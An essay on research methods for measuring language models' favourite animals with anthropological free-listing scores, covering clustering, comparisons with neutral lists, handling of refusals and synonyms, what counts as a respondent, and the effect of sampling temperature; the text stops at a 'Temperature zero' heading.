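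Leckie and colleagues looked for a similar process in five small open models. They used the prompt "Name as many different animals as you can" and asked for just the list. They counted a switch to a new cluster whenever an animal shared no category with the one before it. All five models gave lower probabilities to animals that started a new cluster than to animals that continued one.

The researchers then examined four of the models with a tool that uses activity in a model's middle layers to estimate which words the model is becoming more likely to produce. At each point, they took the 25 strongest words and counted how many were animals from the current category that the model had not yet named. As that number fell, the model became more likely to switch to another category. Words for a category, such as "water", also became more active shortly before the model switched to that category.

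Leckie and colleagues made the models switch more or less often by directly changing their internal activity. Clustering therefore seems to come from how these models produce a list. The models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, and the prompt was neutral. A list of five favourites may cluster less than a list of every animal a model can name.

Clustering can make a salience index misleading. Suppose half of a model's five-item lists begin with octopus and then squid, while the other half begin with dog and don't include squid. Otter comes fourth in every list. Squid and otter both score 0.40 on Smith's S and 0.25 on Sutrop's index, even though only squid's appearance depends on which animal comes first.

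A researcher could find this by scoring the lists that open with octopus separately from the rest. Squid would score 0.8 on Smith's S in the octopus lists and zero in the rest, while otter would score 0.4 in both. That difference wouldn't show that octopus caused the model to name squid, since something else in those runs could have favoured sea creatures from the start. With some models, the researcher can write the beginning of the reply, and so could start some lists with octopus and others with dog to compare how often squid follows each.

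The share of lists that an item opens avoids the problem, because no other item comes before it.

### Likelihood and value in what people think of

The claim that easily recalled items are favoured needs more support. In *What Comes to Mind?* (2018), Bear, Bensinger and colleagues tested whether value affects what people think of when nobody has asked them to judge anything. One group of 100 people estimated either the average or the ideal value of everyday quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. Another 100 people typed the first number that came to mind.

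The first numbers mostly followed the averages, but the ideals also helped predict them. For 29 of the 40 quantities, the mean first number was on the same side of the average as the ideal.

A second experiment used an invented hobby called "flubbing", so that participants had no experience of it. The researchers showed 400 people how many minutes each of 100 others had spent flubbing, with a health grade next to each figure. Some participants learned that more flubbing was healthier, and the rest learned that too much was dangerous. The first number that came to mind averaged 60 minutes in the first group and 34 in the second. Their estimates of the average time differed much less, at 49 and 41 minutes.

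Bear and colleagues then compared two ways in which likelihood and goodness might combine. If the two simply added up, a very good but rare amount could come to mind on the strength of its goodness alone. The answers fitted a product better:

chance of coming to mind ∝ likelihood × goodness

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and the full formula also includes a small constant. Under this rule, something very rare or very bad seldom comes to mind.

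If the rule also holds for animals, which animal comes to mind depends on its likelihood as well as on how much the respondent likes it. Suppose a respondent gives dog a likelihood of 0.30 and a goodness of 0.50, and octopus a likelihood of 0.02 and a goodness of 0.95. The products are 0.150 and 0.019, so dog would come to mind about eight times as often as octopus, even though the respondent rates octopus nearly twice as highly.

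A question about favourites should make goodness count for more, but the experiments don't show how much more. Suppose that it enters the product four times instead of once:

| Animal | Likelihood | Goodness | Neutral question (likelihood × goodness) | Favourites question (likelihood × goodness⁴) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 0.019 |
| octopus | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.019 | 0.016 |

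Dog still comes out slightly ahead. A favourites list can therefore put an animal other than the respondent's favourite first, even when the list depends strongly on what the respondent likes.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues provide better support for the link between recall and favour in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*. They asked participants to imagine having just had dental surgery and needing to avoid food that was moist, seedy or hard to chew. Participants had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food that had come to mind, including those they had immediately rejected, and rated how much they liked each one in general and how well it suited the situation.

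Among the 185 people in the analysis, 66% of the foods that came to mind scored above the midpoint for general liking, and 49% did for suitability. General liking also predicted whether a food came to mind more strongly than suitability did, with standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16. Morris and colleagues conclude from nine experiments that people first think of options that have usually been good, then judge which of them fits the occasion.

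A favourites question is roughly a question about general liking, so this result is encouraging. However, people probably cook more often the foods they like, so frequency could explain some of the apparent effect of liking in the dinner study. The participants were also choosing a meal rather than listing favourites.

Recall can also change when liking doesn't. In *Recall and Consumer Consideration Sets*, Nedungadi (1990) ran two experiments that changed how easily consumers could recall a brand. This affected which brand they chose but not how they evaluated the brands. Nedungadi points out that consumers choosing from memory pick a brand only if they recall it and don't recall another they would have preferred. The same applies to the okapi lover, whose list shows only the best of the animals that came to mind.

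Nedungadi's result also suggests that a list could help predict open choices but measure liking poorly, because recall affects both the list and the choice. So even if a model's lists predict its choices, that would not be enough to show that the lists measure its preferences.

### Frequency and ideals in models

Word frequency, perhaps the most obvious alternative to liking as an explanation for a language model's answers, only partly predicted them in Parikh's census. The top answer was seldom the most frequent word. When asked to pick a word, for example, models gave 122 different words, and the top answer, *serendipity*, ranked 113th among them by frequency. More frequent words tended to be given more often in 82 of the 95 categories where Parikh could calculate a correlation, but the average correlation was only 0.30.

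Parikh concludes that frequency helps to determine which answers are available, but that another factor determines which of them the model gives. That factor could plausibly be typicality, since *oak* and *hammer* look like standard examples of a tree and a tool. It could also be a narrower kind of frequency. The census compared how common words are in general, but a model's answers may depend on how often a word follows a phrase like "trees such as". *Oak* could often follow that phrase without being an especially common word.

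*A Theory of LLM Sampling* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2024) adapted Bear and colleagues' experiments to test whether ideals affect a model's answers. The researchers gave GPT-4 a hundred figures, averaging about 45, for hours spent on an invented hobby called "glubbing". Each figure had a grade beside it, and GPT-4 had to pick a sample number. Its picks averaged 46.7 hours when more glubbing earned better grades and 36.5 when less glubbing did. When the middle of the range earned the best grades, the picks stayed at about 45. GPT-4 also reported the average accurately in every condition, so misjudging the figures doesn't explain the shift.

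The researchers then turned to 500 real quantities, such as daily hours of television, and asked in separate conversations for the average, the ideal and the number itself. If A is the average, I the ideal and S the sampled number, they measured the pull towards the ideal as

α = (A − S) × sign(A − I)

The sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below, so α is positive whenever the sample is on the same side of the average as the ideal. If a model gave an average of 4 hours of television, an ideal of 2 and a sample of 3, α would be 1. GPT-4's α was positive for 304 of the 444 quantities the researchers could score, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

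Skewed distributions could also explain the results for real quantities. A few people who watch television all day raise the average, so a typical person watches less than that. If the ideal is also below the average, an ordinary sample will seem to be pulled towards the ideal. Skew can't explain the glubbing result, because those figures were spread evenly around the mean and the picks moved in opposite directions when the grades were reversed.

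GPT-4 also rated descriptions of teachers, dogs, salads and other things for how average, ideal and typical they were. Its typicality ratings fell on the ideal side of average for 39 of 46 descriptions. If the same is true of animals, even the typical examples in a neutral list partly reflect what the model treats as good.

But an ideal in these experiments is a good grade or a sensible amount of television, and a model can produce the recommended number of hours without favouring anything. The experiments also used numerical quantities, tested models from 2024 or earlier, and never asked for favourites. Sivaprasad and colleagues' results therefore support the idea that value affects what models produce, but not the stronger claim that the order of a favourites list reflects how much the model favours each item.

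Harrington's survey comes closer, because changing the evaluative word changed which animal the models named most often. To find out how much the evaluative word affects a list of favourites, a researcher needs to know what the model would have listed without it.

### Comparing a neutral list with a favourites list

The simplest remedy is to ask for "five animals" in some runs and "your five favourite animals" in others, keeping everything else the same and starting a new conversation for each list. The researcher then compares each animal's score in the two sets.

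The dog and octopus example shows why this can work. Dividing each animal's favourites figure by its neutral figure cancels the likelihood, because likelihood appears once in both. That leaves goodness³, which is 0.125 for dog and 0.857 for octopus. Octopus is now well ahead, which matches the respondent's preference for octopuses.

Real scores won't cancel exactly, because Smith's S depends on position as well as probability and can't rise above 1. Ratios make more sense for the share of lists that an item opens, which is closer to the quantity in the formula. They are still unreliable for rare items, because an animal that opens one neutral list in 100 could just as easily have opened none, which would leave the ratio undefined. For Smith's S, it is safer to report both scores and the difference between them.

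In this invented example, a model has produced a large number of five-item lists of each kind:

| Animal | Neutral list | Favourites list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| octopus | 0.02 | 0.80 | +0.78 |
| dolphin | 0.10 | 0.45 | +0.35 |
| elephant | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| dog | 0.85 | 0.55 | −0.30 |
| lion | 0.45 | 0.10 | −0.35 |
| cat | 0.70 | 0.25 | −0.45 |

Dog has the second-highest score on the favourites list, but it scored higher when the question didn't mention favourites. The octopus result is much better evidence of a preference, because the model hardly ever named octopuses unless the question asked for favourites. Asking for favourites also raised dolphin's score and lowered the scores of dog and elephant, though dolphin still ranks below both.

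A fall in score doesn't show dislike. The item scores in a five-item list always add up to 3 (1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2), so changes in score across all animals must add up to zero. If the scores for octopus and dolphin rise, the scores for other animals must fall, even if the model's attitude to them is neutral or warm.

Similar scores for an animal in both lists are harder to interpret. Suppose that a model favours dogs and puts them first in nearly every list of either kind. Dog would then score close to 1 both times, just as it would if the model named dogs first out of habit. So the comparison can identify a favourite only if the model wouldn't have named it anyway.

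Small differences may also be due to chance. An item's score in a single list lies between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation across lists can't be much above 0.5. With 100 lists of each kind, the standard error of the difference is at most about 0.07, so a difference of 0.14 or more is unlikely to come from sampling alone. Differences between wordings add uncertainty, so the researcher should use several matched pairs of questions.

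Nobody appears to have tried this comparison on models. Parikh has published all the census transcripts, which include answers to a neutral request for an animal. A researcher could make a rough start by asking some of the same models for one favourite animal and comparing the answers, though the neutral ones would be older and only one word each.

### What the comparison leaves in

If Bear and colleagues' findings carry over to lists, people already lean towards good things when they answer a neutral question. Sivaprasad and colleagues found a similar lean in models. Subtracting the neutral list's score would therefore remove some of the liking the researcher wants to measure, and the difference would tend to understate preferences for things that are both common and well liked.

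The training data contain many sentences in which people name their favourite animals, and a model can learn which animals usually appear in them. The neutral list can't correct for this, because the pattern only matters when the question contains the word "favourite". A third list could help, using a request such as "List five animals that people often call their favourites." If octopus scores high on the model's own favourites list and low on this one, the model is probably not just repeating common answers.

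Another difficulty is that post-training gives the assistant a character with a name, a manner and perhaps some tastes. A model's list of favourites may reflect only that character's tastes, just as a novelist who hates opera can write the diary of an opera lover. The neutral list doesn't solve this, because the character's tastes are likely to appear specifically in the answers that mention favourites.

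A researcher could collect both kinds of list under several character names, as in the informal tests of Kimi K2, and from the base model if the developer has released it. If octopus rose above its neutral score only for the default assistant, the preference would seem to belong to that character. If it rose for every character, post-training of one persona would be a less likely explanation, although all the characters could still share a habit from the training data. Sivaprasad and colleagues' results give some reason to expect shared leanings. The largest Llama 3 base model they tested gave samples on the ideal side of average for 73% of quantities, and its post-trained version did so for 78%.

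How much this matters depends on the study's purpose. To predict which baby names an assistant will recommend to parents, a researcher can study the character's tastes directly, because the parents will be talking to the character. Researchers who want evidence about a model's welfare need to know whether the model has any preferences apart from the character's, and comparing two lists cannot settle that.

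## What to exclude and what to merge before counting

Before scoring a model's replies, a researcher has to decide which ones contain an answer, which items belong in the domain, and which words name the same thing. Anthropologists have rules for these decisions, but they devised them for people, and no one appears to have tested them on a model's lists of favourites. The five invented lists from the worked example can still show how each rule affects the scores. Their Smith's S scores were 0.91 for octopus, 0.52 for crow, 0.51 for dolphin, 0.17 for otter, 0.15 for elephant and 0.04 for cat.

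### Refusals and disclaimers

*Practical Guidance for Studies Using Freelisting Interviews* treats short lists from people as a possible sign of a badly conceived question, and advises interviewers to clarify unclear replies after the respondent has finished. A model may instead give a short list because its developer trained it to describe itself in a certain way.

Hesitant replies vary in content. In the comments on *Language Models Don't Accurately Describe How They Would Answer*, John Baez quotes Claude Opus 4.5's reply to a question about its second-favourite animal. The reply begins with doubt about whether the model has favourites, then adds that octopuses came to mind "pretty quickly". Another commenter quotes a reply from Microsoft's Copilot that denies having personal favourites but offers to describe animals that are often admired, beginning with the octopus.

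Claude Opus 4.5's octopus can reasonably count as an answer, because the model went on to respond to the question. Copilot's reply belongs with the refusals, even though it looks more like a free list, because it answers a different question, about what people admire. A program that searched the replies for animal names would count both as answers.

Some researchers ask a second question when a model refuses to choose. Schwitzgebel asked "If you had to choose?", and his octopus total of 37 out of 40 includes two answers that came only after this prompt. The follow-up resembles an interviewer's request for clarification, but it also pressures the model to pick something. Researchers who use one should record the first and later replies separately.

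Suppose that the worked example had a sixth run, and the model refused. If the researcher counts the refusal as an empty list, octopus falls from 0.91 to 0.76 on Smith's S and from 0.71 to 0.60 on Sutrop's index. Every other animal also loses a sixth of its score, so the order stays the same. If r is the share of runs that end in a refusal, then

score over all runs = (1 − r) × score over answered runs

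This holds for both indices, because a refusal changes only N, the number of lists.

Counting refusals can't change which animal ranks first for a single model, but it can reverse a comparison between models. If one model refuses in 60% of its runs and octopus scores 0.9 in the rest, its score over all runs is 0.36. If a second model never refuses and octopus scores 0.5, the first model has the higher score when the researcher leaves refusals out, but the second does when the researcher counts them.

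Excluding a model that mostly refuses to answer may hardly change the results of a pooled survey. Claude Sonnet 4, one such model, supplied 113 of Harrington's 2,486 replies. Even if it had refused every time, excluding those replies would have raised octopus's share only from 37% to 39%.

The argument for counting refusals is that they are part of how the model responds. Someone who asks Claude Sonnet 4 for its favourite animal will usually not get one, and a table that omits refusals doesn't show this. Such a table may also rest on very few runs. If refusals are excluded, octopus gets a perfect score whether a model names it in all 100 runs or names it in ten and refuses in the other 90.

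The argument for excluding refusals is that a refusal may be a trained formula that comes before a stable answer. When Harrington and a friend first put the question to five companies' chatbots, they got octopus every time, even from models that had just explained why AIs have no preferences. If a reply sometimes ends after the formula, counting it as an empty list mixes how the developer taught the model to talk about itself with what the model names when it does answer. But nobody can observe the answer that a refusal replaced, so this explanation is hard to test.

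Neither argument settles the matter for every study, because the refusal rate matters a great deal to someone studying what users see and less to someone comparing octopuses with dogs. It is best to report the refusal rate separately and give the index with and without refusals. Some researchers instead divide each item's score by the top item's score, as Jonas and colleagues did in a study of paediatricians that *Practical Guidance* describes. Crow then gets 57% whether or not refusals are counted, but the top item gets 100% for every model, so the result can't show how dominant that item is.

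Researchers should record technical failures separately from refusals. A reasoning model may return an empty reply because it used up its token allowance before answering, which isn't evidence of reluctance. Researchers can repeat a run that failed this way, but they shouldn't keep repeating a refused prompt until the model produces a list.

### Items outside the domain

Anthropologists have good reason to keep items that seem out of place. The Lewo speaker who listed *plate* and *garden* under food showed the researchers where the category's boundary lay, and they would have lost that finding if they had deleted those words.

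A model's unusual items are more likely to be mistakes, but some are valid. Parikh checked a sample of 22 answers that only Microsoft's Phi-4 had given in the one-word census. Fifteen were valid, including *pectolite* and *chrysanthemum*, and most of the others were in the wrong category, such as *barometer* for a type of weather. Deleting every unfamiliar answer would have removed more valid answers than mistakes.

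The researcher needs a written definition of the domain to decide borderline cases. For example, humans are animals, and they made up 16% of the answers when Harrington asked for the greatest animal. The definition might cover any real animal, living or extinct, including humans, but exclude dragons.

Researchers also have to decide how to treat the gap that a rejected item leaves. If a model lists dragon, octopus and crow, and the researcher rejects dragon, octopus scores 0.67 on Smith's S if first place stays empty and 1 if octopus moves up. Leaving the gap is more faithful to the reply, because the model did not name octopus first.

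### Variants, synonyms and repeats

*Practical Guidance* recommends merging words in three rounds. The first merges grammatical forms, such as "smell" and "smells". The second adds synonyms, such as "scent", and the third adds similar concepts, such as "perfume" and "deodorant". Reviewers should not know which respondents produced which words. In one study of early psychosis, two researchers combined the synonyms and a third reviewed the result.

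How much to merge depends on the research question. Del Viva and colleagues corrected *fuxia* to *fucsia* and merged two word orders of the Italian for straw yellow. But they counted *arancione* and *arancio*, two variants of the word for orange, separately because they were studying the words themselves. In a study of favourite animals, "octopuses" and "octopi" should count together, as should "orca" and "killer whale", because the study is about the animals rather than their names. The third round of merging is riskier because a model could favour octopuses but not squid, even though the two are similar.

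Models make few typing errors, but they often add bold type, emoji, Latin names or reasons for each choice. Software can remove much of this. *SemNetCleaner* (Christensen, 2021) is a free package that checks spelling against dictionaries, removes plurals and gives the same result each time. Reviewers who decide which items are synonyms should not see which model or wording produced a list, just as reviewers of people's lists should not see the respondents' age or sex.

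Merging can also create repeats, as Purzycki and Jamieson-Lane point out. If a researcher merges "orca" and "killer whale", a list that contains both now names the same animal twice. Keeping only the first mention prevents the repeat from raising the animal's score, but the researcher must still decide whether to shorten the list. In their example of apple, apple and strawberry, strawberry scores 0.33 if the length stays at three, as it does in their software, and 0.5 if the length falls to two. The shorter length makes more sense for favourites, since the list contains only two different things.

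### Birds, crows and ravens

Items can also differ in how general they are. One run might name birds, another crows and a third ravens. *Considerations for Collecting Freelists in the Field* (2005) warns that free listing doesn't work well with broad topics, because people leave items out and cluster their answers as they work through subcategories. It recommends successive lists, each on a narrower domain. A researcher could ask a model for its favourite animals, then for its favourite birds in new conversations.

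Combining answers from different taxonomic levels can change a ranking. For example, Schwitzgebel counted eight answers as corvids, including crows, ravens and the corvid family itself. If he had counted these separately, their lead over octopus would have looked smaller.

In the worked example, merging dolphin and otter into "aquatic mammals" gives the group 0.55 on Smith's S if the researcher counts only the first mention in each list and keeps the original list lengths. The group then ranks above crow, which stays at 0.52, but the two tie at 0.36 on Sutrop's index. If the researcher instead added the scores of both mentions, the group would get 0.68 on Smith's S, and its score in the fifth list would exceed the maximum of 1.

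If a merged group takes the position of its first-mentioned member in each list, and list lengths stay unchanged, the group can never score lower on Smith's S than its highest-scoring member. This gives broad groups an advantage over single animals that is unrelated to preference. The simplest remedy is to choose a level of detail before counting, such as the everyday name of an animal, and merge only narrower terms into it. "Common raven" becomes "raven", but "bird" remains a separate item because nobody can tell which bird the model would have named. A second table can show the broader groups.

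### Items copied from the prompt

Interviewers often begin with a practice question because people aren't used to answering in lists. *Practical Guidance* suggests asking respondents to list all the animals they can think of. That is harmless in a health study but would be a poor choice for a study of animals.

An example in a prompt is a bigger problem for a model, because the model computes every item from the text before it. If the prompt gives "dog, horse, owl" to show the format, a later "owl" could be copied from the prompt. Deleting owl doesn't solve this, since the model might have named it anyway, and the example may also have made other birds more likely. The researcher should describe the format in words or take the example from another domain, such as tools. If the data already exist, a second set of runs with a different example would show which items depend on the example.

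### Rare items and long lists

Anthropologists usually drop items that very few people name. Del Viva and colleagues cite Sutrop's advice that, with more than 50 respondents, a word listed by three or fewer probably belongs to those people's personal vocabulary. They set their own threshold at five people, partly to keep the list manageable. This left 96 of 337 colour terms, whereas a threshold of four would have left 112.

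When all the runs come from the same model, a rare item may simply be an unlikely draw. An animal with a 1% chance of appearing in any given list has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 lists. A single appearance is therefore weak evidence that an animal is a favourite, but the number of animals that appear only once shows how varied the model's answers are.

Researchers who pool several models should apply the threshold for dropping rare items to each model separately. In Harrington's survey, a rule that keeps only animals named by at least three models could remove the tiger, which is Grok 3's usual answer.

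The researcher should remove rare items only after calculating the scores. In the worked example, cat appears once, at the end of a list of five. Deleting it first shortens that list to four. This lowers otter's score on Smith's S from 0.17 to 0.15, tying it with elephant, even though otter's position in the list hasn't changed.

To decide how many items to report, researchers often plot the scores from highest to lowest and look for an "elbow", the point where the curve levels off. Del Viva and colleagues note that colour lists don't always produce a clear break. The invented animal scores have two breaks, a drop of 0.39 after octopus and one of 0.34 after dolphin, so a researcher could report either one favourite or three. It is better to publish all the scores and use the elbow only to decide what to show in a chart.

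Cutting the lists short has a larger effect. *Practical Guidance* favours letting people name as many items as they like, but a model can keep going well past anything that could be called a favourite. If the researcher keeps only the first three animals in each invented list, crow scores clearly higher than dolphin (0.47 to 0.40), and elephant overtakes otter (0.10 to 0.07). Asking for a fixed number of items makes cutting unnecessary.

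### Removing the leading item

When one animal, such as octopus, dominates the lists, a researcher may want to know which others the model favours. One way to find out is to delete octopus from the finished lists and move every animal below it up a place.

| Animal | Smith's S, original | Smith's S, octopus deleted | Sutrop's index, original | Sutrop's index, octopus deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
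| crow | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| dolphin | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| otter | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| elephant | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| cat | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

When octopus is removed and the items below it move up, crow and dolphin tie on Smith's S, and elephant overtakes otter. Elephant gains most because one of its lists contained only octopus and elephant. Elephant is now the only item in that list and scores 1 there, although the model had put it last. Leaving octopus out of the table without moving the other items up leaves their scores unchanged.

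Telling the model to list its favourite animals "other than octopus" is different from deleting octopus from its lists. The model answers a new question that contains the word "octopus", and it can fill the free place with an animal it hadn't listed before. Deletion leaves only the other animals the model listed when octopus was available, including any squid that octopus may have prompted.

Schwitzgebel's results suggest that deleting an answer afterwards can give a very different result from excluding it in the question. Deleting octopus from the 40 answers to the plain question leaves only three answers, all of them dolphins named by Gemini. But in the 12 conversations where most models had already given octopus as their second favourite, they mostly named corvids as their favourite, and none named a dolphin. However, 12 is a small sample, and these conversations didn't use the words "other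 than octopus".

### How the one-word census cleaned its answers

One-word answers needed little cleaning in Parikh's census. The program removed punctuation and emoji and kept only the last word of each reply, so "A common color is blue." became *blue*. It rejected bare acknowledgements, single letters, stray formatting code and replies of more than 15 words. Of the 78,708 replies, 99.5% passed.

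A reviewed table then merged variants such as *t-rex* and *tyrannosaurus*. On the 31 prompts from the earlier versions of the census, the models' ranking by how unusual their answers were correlated at 0.999 with the ranking under the old scoring, which had no such table. Removing answers taken from multi-word replies and answers that only repeated the category's name also barely changed the ranking.

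These figures are reassuring about the census but less so about lists of favourites. "Valid" meant only that a reply had a usable form, so *barometer* counted as a type of weather. The correlation also compares models across many categories, so a change to one animal would barely affect it. Because a study of favourites ranks the animals themselves, merging two of them can change the result.

The same program would damage longer replies. Keeping only the last word would turn "red panda" into *panda*, "mantis shrimp" into *shrimp*, and "Octopus, though I don't really have favourites" into *favourites*. The 15-word limit would discard many of the replies that open with a disclaimer, and so treat hesitant answers as technical failures. Lists also require decisions that single-word answers don't, such as whether to count a second mention and whether an animal named in an explanation is part of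 the list.

### Using a second model as coder

A researcher with thousands of long replies may want another language model to sort them. Tagliabue and Dung, for example, used one to extract keywords from conversations. A model can recognise that "killer whale" means orca or that Copilot was declining to answer, which a simple program would miss.

Some evidence suggests that models can find useful groups in people's lists. *Context-Aware Automatic Coding of Category Fluency Using LLMs* fed each person's list into a model and grouped the items by the model's attention patterns, which show how strongly it links each word to earlier ones. People pause longer before starting a new cluster, and this extra pause was up to 30% longer at the model's boundaries than at those of a standard fixed scheme.

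The pauses gave those researchers an independent check on the model's groups. A model's written list has no pauses, so a study of favourites has to compare the coding model with people. Two people should code the same random sample of replies without seeing the coding model's decisions, and the researcher should compare all three sets of codes.

Simple agreement can mislead when one label is common. If 10% of replies are refusals, a coder that labels every reply an answer will agree with a careful person 90% of the time and find no refusals. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

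κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is also 90%, so kappa is zero. The researcher should calculate kappa separately for refusals and for merging, because a coder can be good at one and poor at the other.

Automatic measures can also reflect style instead of content. In a pilot for the census, Parikh applied a numerical measure of distance in meaning to free-form answers, and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 was the clearest outlier. On inspection, the distance came from the model's wordiness and formatting. With one-word answers, ERNIE 4.5 was in the more conventional half of the models.

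To merge items, the coder can work from the list of distinct items instead of every reply. It proposes which names belong together, a person reviews the table, and a program applies it. This treats each word the same way every time, and a table of a few hundred entries is short enough to check by hand. To identify refusals, the coder has to read the whole reply, so the researcher should keep a record of the coder's model version, prompt and individual decisions. A coder from a different developer is less likely to share the tendencies of the model under study.

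### What to report

*Practical Guidance* recommends letting categories emerge from the answers instead of setting rules beforehand. This preserves the respondents' own words, but it also lets a researcher choose the merges that favour a particular result. With a model, the researcher can easily avoid this problem by building the rules from the answers in a pilot set of runs, fixing them, and then collecting new runs for the results.

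A published study should include:

- the rules and the table of merged terms, with the date on which the researcher fixed them;
- the raw replies, including refusals and failed runs, as Parikh and Harrington have provided;
- the refusal rate for each model and wording, with the index calculated both with and without refusals;
- the coder's agreement with people, if a model did any of the coding;
- the ranking under each defensible rule, changing one rule at a time from the main analysis.

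All combinations of five decisions with two options each would produce 32 versions of the table, which few readers would study. Changing one rule at a time produces only six, including the main version, and is enough to show whether octopus stays first and which rule determines the order of otter and elephant.

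## Temperature, repeated runs and what counts as a respondent

Smith's S and Sutrop's index both divide by N, the number of lists. In anthropology, N is also the number of people, because each respondent gives one list. With a language model, a hundred lists can come from one model, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a respondent before interpreting the scores. The researcher also has to choose a temperature, which can change a score considerably even though the model is the same.

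### What a hundred runs of one model measure

Anthropologists use salience to describe groups. Thompson and Zhang's *Comparative cultural salience* uses free lists to compare how salient the same items are to different groups. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) explain that the more informants independently give the same answer, the more likely it is to be correct in their culture. Asking one informant the same question ten times would add very little.

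Each repeated run of a model starts a new conversation, which contains no trace of the earlier answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) says such runs may be independent draws from one model's distribution of answers. But they are not independent like answers from different people, since every run uses the same parameters and the same training. A hundred runs are therefore a large sample of one model's answers, but they still include only one member of the population of models.

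For a single model, S estimates the average item score that an animal would get over infinitely many runs with the same prompt and settings. If a model puts octopus first in 60% of its lists and omits it from the rest, S approaches 0.6 as the number of runs grows. More runs of that model won't show whether other models favour octopuses. If the researcher changes the temperature, system prompt or model version, there is a new average to estimate.

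Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, distinguishes the unit of observation, which is one reply, from the experimental unit, which is the smallest thing the researcher samples independently, and the unit of analysis, which is the level at which the researcher draws a conclusion. The experimental unit is the run when a study repeats runs of one model, and the model when it compares several. Analysing replies as if each came from a separate participant is an error called pseudoreplication.

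### Models as respondents

A researcher who wants to know what language models in general favour can treat each model, rather than each run, as a respondent, but this changes what a score means. If one model names octopus in 40% of its single-answer runs, octopus scores 0.4, and a user of that model has a 40% chance of getting octopus each time. Octopus also scores 0.4 if four models out of ten always name it and the other six never do, but then the answer depends entirely on which model the user asks.

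Adding runs does little to improve an estimate for models in general. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, cites the statistician Kish's "design effect", which measures how much information repeated answers lose:

DEFF = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

Here n is the number of runs per model and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same model. If ρ is 0, knowing which model answered doesn't help to predict the answer. If ρ is 1, each model gives the same answer on every run. Dividing the total number of replies by DEFF gives the equivalent number of independent replies.

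Harrington's survey of favourite animals covers 22 models, with 113 runs each. If ρ were 0.5, DEFF would be 57 and the 2,486 replies would give about as much information as 44 independent ones. The margin of error on octopus's 37% share would grow from about 2 percentage points to about 14. The wider margin applies to conclusions about models in general, while the narrower one is appropriate for statements about those 22 models alone.

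Small panels also make false positives more common. According to *GYROval*, significance tests that should give a false positive 5% of the time do so 8% to 12% of the time when a study ranks 11 to 20 models, and a common minimum is about 50 models. Lin doubts that one cutoff suits every design, and advises treating results from very few models as descriptions of those models only.

Models are also related to one another. Parikh found that for 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected by chance. Sixteen of the 105 models in the census were GPT models. Leaving out each model's relatives barely changed the ranking of models by how unusual their answers were, but a ranking of favourite animals could change more. A researcher can check this by repeating the analysis with one model from each family.

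Two model names may refer to the same model. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, tested how far models can count identical items and found that a model's mistakes were distinctive enough to identify it. They then tested a reseller of several companies' models. All eight Claude names they tried led to a single model, and the GPT and Grok names led to one small OpenAI model. The operator later confirmed this. A survey that used several of these names would have counted one model as several respondents.

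Some studies give each model one vote, for its most frequent answer. This stops a model with many runs from dominating the results, but it discards information. A model that names octopus in 51% of runs and dolphin in 49% counts the same as one that always names octopus. If the models have equal numbers of runs, computing Smith's S for each item within each model and then averaging across models avoids both problems.

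### Personas as respondents

A third approach gives the model a different character in each run. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), which argues against using models as substitutes for people, says the usual prompt contains a description of a person or group, such as American women over 40, followed by a stimulus and a questionnaire. When asked for favourites, the model might answer once as a nurse and once as a retired fisherman.

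The resulting score measures how often the model attributes an animal to the characters on the researcher's list. A list with many fishermen may lead the model to name more fish, so part of the variety comes from the researcher's choice of characters. A hundred personas also share one set of parameters, which makes them less independent than a hundred people.

Personas don't guarantee varied answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) evaluated models adapted to answer surveys as members of demographic groups. At low temperatures, almost all the answers to each of several questions converged on one option. Higher temperatures reduced this problem but produced more invalid answers.

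Runs without an assigned persona are better suited to studying a model's own spontaneous preferences. Assigning different personas can help check whether an animal still ranks first.

### How temperature changes the scores

Temperature changes the probabilities of the next token before the software draws one. If a token has probability p at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

p(T) = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

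The sum runs over all the possible tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. At T = 0.5, the formula squares each probability, and at T = 2, it takes the square root. Suppose that a model can name only three animals and each name is a single token:

| Animal | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| octopus | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| dolphin | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.19 |

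If the model names one animal per run, these probabilities are also the expected scores on both indices. Octopus's score ranges from 0.47 to 0.78 depending on the temperature, but the animals' order never changes, because the temperature formula keeps larger probabilities larger. A researcher who tested one model at temperature 0.5 and another at temperature 2 could report very different scores even if the two models had identical probabilities before temperature was applied.

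Scores for lists change in a less regular way. If the model lists all three animals, and the remaining animals keep their relative probabilities after each choice, octopus scores 0.92, 0.84 and 0.77 on Smith's S at the three temperatures. Dog stays close to 0.69 because the model lists it first less often at lower temperatures but also last less often, and the two effects nearly cancel.

Lowering the temperature can change the order of the most likely answers when a name takes more than one token. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model begins its answer with *octopus* 40% of the time and *red* 60% of the time, and that *red* is followed by *panda* in 60% of cases and *fox* in 40%. Octopus is then the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.40, against 0.36 for red panda and 0.24 for red fox. At temperature 0.5, red panda leads with 0.48 and octopus falls to 0.31, because the lower temperature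 makes *red* more likely as a first token even though it leads to two different animals.

The formula is exact for single tokens but only a rough guide to complete answers. A model may open with a disclaimer or reason for several paragraphs before it names an animal, and temperature affects every token it generates. In a long list, a different first animal can also change all the later ones.

### Temperature zero

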